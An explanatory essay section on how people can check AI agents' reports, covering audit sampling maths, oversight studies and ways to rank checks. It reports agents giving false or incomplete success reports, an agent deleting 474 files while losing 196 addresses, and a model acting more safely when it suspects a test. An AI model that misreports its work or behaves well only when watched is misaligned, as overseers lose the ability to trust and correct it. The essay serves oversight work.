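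Articles 12 and 19 of the Act don't mention hashes, signatures or a copy held by someone else. Article 15 has separate cybersecurity requirements, which may lead some providers to protect their logs better. But a provider could apparently satisfy both articles on logs with ordinary files that it alone holds and can edit.

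## How should limited checking effort be spent?

A sound log is useful only if someone compares the agent's report with it. The three investigators of the Hugging Face incident spent six days on this, which few users can do. Most people check far less, and they often misjudge how well they have checked.

### How people check agents now

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) is based on interviews with 17 experienced developers about how they oversee coding agents. The developers rarely watched an agent work, and many skimmed or spot-checked its output afterwards. They often treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and assumed that the agent had followed its plan. Some trusted the agent when they didn't know the programming language or library, but one developer read and approved every line of code for serious projects. Twelve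 of the 17 worked for the same company as the researchers. Most gave their agents small tasks, so people may check long runs differently.

In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) watched four software engineers use an agent to write a script that copied data between Excel files. Most read the plan carefully, but their attention fell once the agent began producing code. They judged the work mainly by whether the spreadsheet looked right. Afterwards, none knew how many functions the script contained, and only two understood what the first one did. Four people are too few to show how common this is.

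A better display of the agent's work might help people check it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find a child's price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

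After trying three designs in the second study, the researchers built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence for each. In the third study, every participant judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary display. Half the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
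| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.17 | 4.60 |
| Average confidence after accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |

The gain in accuracy was only two more correct judgements out of 48, which could easily be chance. Confidence rose most when participants had accepted a wrong answer. The researchers suspect this was partly because the interface showed a green check mark whenever the agent's own account indicated that it had met a requirement, even if it hadn't.

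*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) found similar overconfidence in a larger study. Each of the 36 participants worked on six programming tasks, and in two of the tasks the agent's code had a defect that the supplied tests missed. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions, but fixed the defect in just 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

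An obvious failure made participants more alert, but apparently not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks that came straight after a failed test, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, and the tasks differed in difficulty.

### Random audits

Since a reviewer's confidence is a poor guide to which reports need another look, it makes sense to choose some of them at random. If a fraction p of all reports are false, the probability that n random checks find at least one false report is:

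1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 5% of reports are false, 59 checks find at least one with a probability of 95% (1 − 0.95⁵⁹).

An audit that finds no false reports still indicates how common they could be. If 1% of reports were false, 300 checks would find none only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰), so the true rate is probably below about 1%. Under the rule of three, a statistical shortcut that *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from 0 to about 3/n if n checks find nothing. The total number of reports hardly affects this range, as long as it is much larger than the sample. But a rate just below 1% would still mean almost 100 false reports in every 10,000.

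Both calculations fail if the sample isn't random. In *What My Checks Missed After an AI Agent Deleted 474 Files*, a user describes asking an agent to tidy a folder of notes. The agent copied web addresses from the notes into a table and deleted 474 files. The user confirmed the number of deletions, opened four files the agent had kept, and compared about eight rows of the table with the original notes. Everything matched, but 196 addresses were missing from the table because the agent's program had copied only the first address from each note.

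The user had picked rows from the finished table, so the check could not find addresses that were missing from it. Ninety of the original notes contained addresses that the program had missed. If all 90 were among the 474 deleted notes, a random sample of eight deleted notes would have included at least one of them more than 80% of the time.

The calculations also fail if the check misses errors. Suppose a reviewer recognises only 40% of false reports, close to the share of hidden defects that Dissanayake's participants fixed. If 5% of reports are false, each check has a 2% chance of finding one. Fifty-nine checks then have about a 70% chance of finding at least one, and reaching 95% takes 149 checks. After 300 checks that find nothing, the upper limit on the share of false reports is 2.5% instead of 1%. If the check can never detect a certain kind of false report, more checks won't help.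 *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* similarly warns that when a drug trial finds no harmful effects, readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them.

A random sample can show that false reports are rare, but showing that one long report contains no false claims takes many more checks. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, calculate how many. Suppose that half of all reports are entirely true and the other half contain two false claims each. If a reviewer checks five claims in a ten-claim report and finds nothing wrong, the probability that the whole report is true rises from 50% to 82%. In a report with 80 claims, the same five checks raise it to only 53%, and reaching 80% takes 40 checks. An agent that pads its report with trivial true statements therefore makes random checks less informative.

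*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) combines random checks with targeted ones. The method scores each output on how trustworthy it seems. An expert checks every output that scores below a threshold and a random few of the rest, because errors in high-scoring outputs would otherwise go unnoticed.

The threshold moves as the expert finds errors. Suppose the goal is to let only 10% of errors escape, and the expert spot-checks 5% of the outputs that score above the threshold. Each error found in a spot check represents about 20 errors among those outputs, so it raises the threshold by 17 fixed-size steps ((1 − 0.05 − 0.10) / 0.05). Each error found below the threshold lowers it by a tenth of a step. In the long run, the share of errors that escape settles near 10% even if the scores are poor, but poor scores require more checks. This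 guarantee assumes that the expert never misses an error, and it is weak when errors are rare.

### Which claims to check first

Random sampling gives a $5 refund the same chance of a check as the deletion of a customer database, so high-stakes claims need checks of their own. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends deciding in advance how much oversight to require for each type of action, including payments, deletions, permission changes and messages to outsiders. High-impact actions would generally need a person's approval.

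Asking users to approve every step can backfire. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. Requiring approval only for irreversible actions may be manageable. In the coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, only 1,148 actions (0.3%), or about one for every five sessions, matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as bulk deletions. The patterns would miss other irreversible actions, such as sending an email.

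One way to rank the possible checks is to estimate how much harm each would prevent per minute of a reviewer's time:

value per minute = p × c × h / t

Here p is the probability that the claim is false, c is the probability that the check would reveal this, h is the harm the reviewer could then prevent, and t is the time in minutes.

Suppose agents make three claims. The first is that a customer has returned a $500 item and should get a refund. The second is that a code change passes all its tests. The third is that the agent read 60 medical papers for a literature review and that none of them mentions liver damage. The figures in this example are invented.

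| Check | p | c | h | t | Value per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the return before paying the refund | 4% | 95% | $500 | 2 | $9.50 |
| Look up the return after paying | 4% | 95% | $100 | 2 | $1.90 |
| Rerun the tests before releasing the code | 10% | 90% | $300 | 1 | $27.00 |
| Check in the log whether the agent opened every paper | 50% | 60% | $10,000 | 5 | $600.00 |
| Read all 60 papers | 50% | 90% | $10,000 | 1,200 | $3.75 |

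The refund check is worth five times as much before the payment as after it, because the company may not get the money back. A faulty code change does less harm here because the developer can restore the old version. That would not be true if the new code had already damaged customers' data.

The literature review has no direct effect, but a doctor or a company may act on it. Reading every paper is slow, so the reviewer should start with the log. If it shows that the agent opened only 41 of the 60 papers, the reviewer can read the other 19. If the agent opened all 60, the probability that the claim is false falls from 50% to about 29%. Reading them all is then worth about $2.14 a minute, which is still worthwhile if the reviewer's time costs $1 a minute.

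Rough guesses at these figures are often enough. For example, the log check would still come first if the harm were a tenth as great. People are also more likely to do checks that take little effort. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites five experiments in which people engaged more with checking an AI system's answers when checking took less effort or when mistakes mattered more.

*Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar formula that also favours errors a reviewer can easily correct. The test used 720 answers, half of them wrong, and assumed that a reviewer had time for 144. Ranking by risk alone selected about 43 correctable errors, while the formula selected about 102. Both methods left about 60% of the wrong answers unreviewed, but the formula left more of the severe errors unreviewed, because these were often harder to correct. The formula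 would therefore suit refunds or deletions poorly, since a reviewer who can't correct a false claim can still stop the action.

### Does a good record earn lighter checking?

There is a good case for checking a reliable agent less. If 300 random audits have found no false reports, the next will probably find none either, and the reviewer could spend the time on a newer agent or a riskier task. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users already approve more steps automatically but interrupt the agent more often when something seems unusual. This works for visible problems, but a plausible false report gives users no reason to interrupt.

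A record can also go out of date quickly. Reaching 300 audits at ten a week takes 30 weeks, but Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 about five months after Fable 5. The new model may be more honest, but audits of the old one can't establish that.

An agent's record on one kind of task also may not apply to another. In Advani's customer-service runs, for example, false reports of success were far more common in some settings than in others. Suppose an agent has had 300 audits, 290 on short tasks and ten on long ones, and none found a false report. The upper limit on the rate of false reports is then about 1% for short tasks but about 26% for long ones.

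An agent may also behave better when it expects a check. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that controlled simulated robots. One model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24% of cases when its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the other cases. The suspicion may not have caused the difference, since the situations may have differed in other ways. In one case, a model considered refusing an instruction because it thought it was being tested, but then carried the instruction out.

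An agent's instructions may matter as well as its model. In a small set of trials, *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) found that a model playing a sceptical character spoke the most about being tested. The paper therefore suggests measuring this awareness separately for each configuration.

If companies wait until agents have finished before choosing which reports to audit, an agent will find it hard to behave well only in the runs that will be checked. An agent that knows about the audits may be more careful in every run, but only while the audits continue.

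Lighter checking also makes it take longer to discover that an agent has started to misreport. If a company audits one report in 50, the agent will produce an average of 50 false reports by the time an audit catches one. If the company audits one in five, the average is five. These averages don't depend on how often the agent misreports, though rare false reports take longer to accumulate. A company can therefore set its minimum audit rate by deciding how many false reports it could tolerate before discovering a problem.

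A model's good record on one kind of task is a sensible reason to audit its low-stakes reports on that kind of task less often. It is a much weaker reason to stop checking before large payments or permanent deletions, where the harm from one false claim can outweigh the effort saved by skipping years of checks.

### Claims passed from agent to agent

Errors accumulate when agents rely on one another's work. Suppose five agents work in sequence, and each has a 5% chance of adding a false claim that the next one accepts. If the errors are independent, the probability that the final report contains no false claims is 0.95⁵, or 77%. With ten agents it is 60%. Even if the errors are not independent, the probability of at least one false claim is at most the sum of the individual probabilities, or 25% for five agents.

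Relaying a claim can also make it seem better supported than it is. Suppose one agent says it has checked a set of customer records, and two others repeat this without looking at them. If the first agent's statement raises the probability that it did the check from 80% to 89%, a reader who treats the three statements as independent will reach 97%, even though the repetitions add no evidence. Each agent should state in its report whether it checked a claim itself or received it from another agent, and link to the original evidence.

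The best place for a check depends on what it can detect. In the five-agent example, suppose a check catches and corrects 80% of false claims. Checking after every agent reduces the chance of a false final report from 23% to 4.9%. A single check at the end that detects false reports equally well reduces it to 4.5%, with one check instead of five. An end-state check may be this reliable for claims about the result. For a claim such as "I read every file", the reviewer has to check the log of the agent that first made it.

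Even if every agent's report is true, the whole job may be unfinished. The user whose notes lost 196 addresses had also asked eight agents to convert one set of files each. Each agent finished its set and reported success, but none updated the shared tracking document with all eight results. The user discovered this only by reading the reports together.
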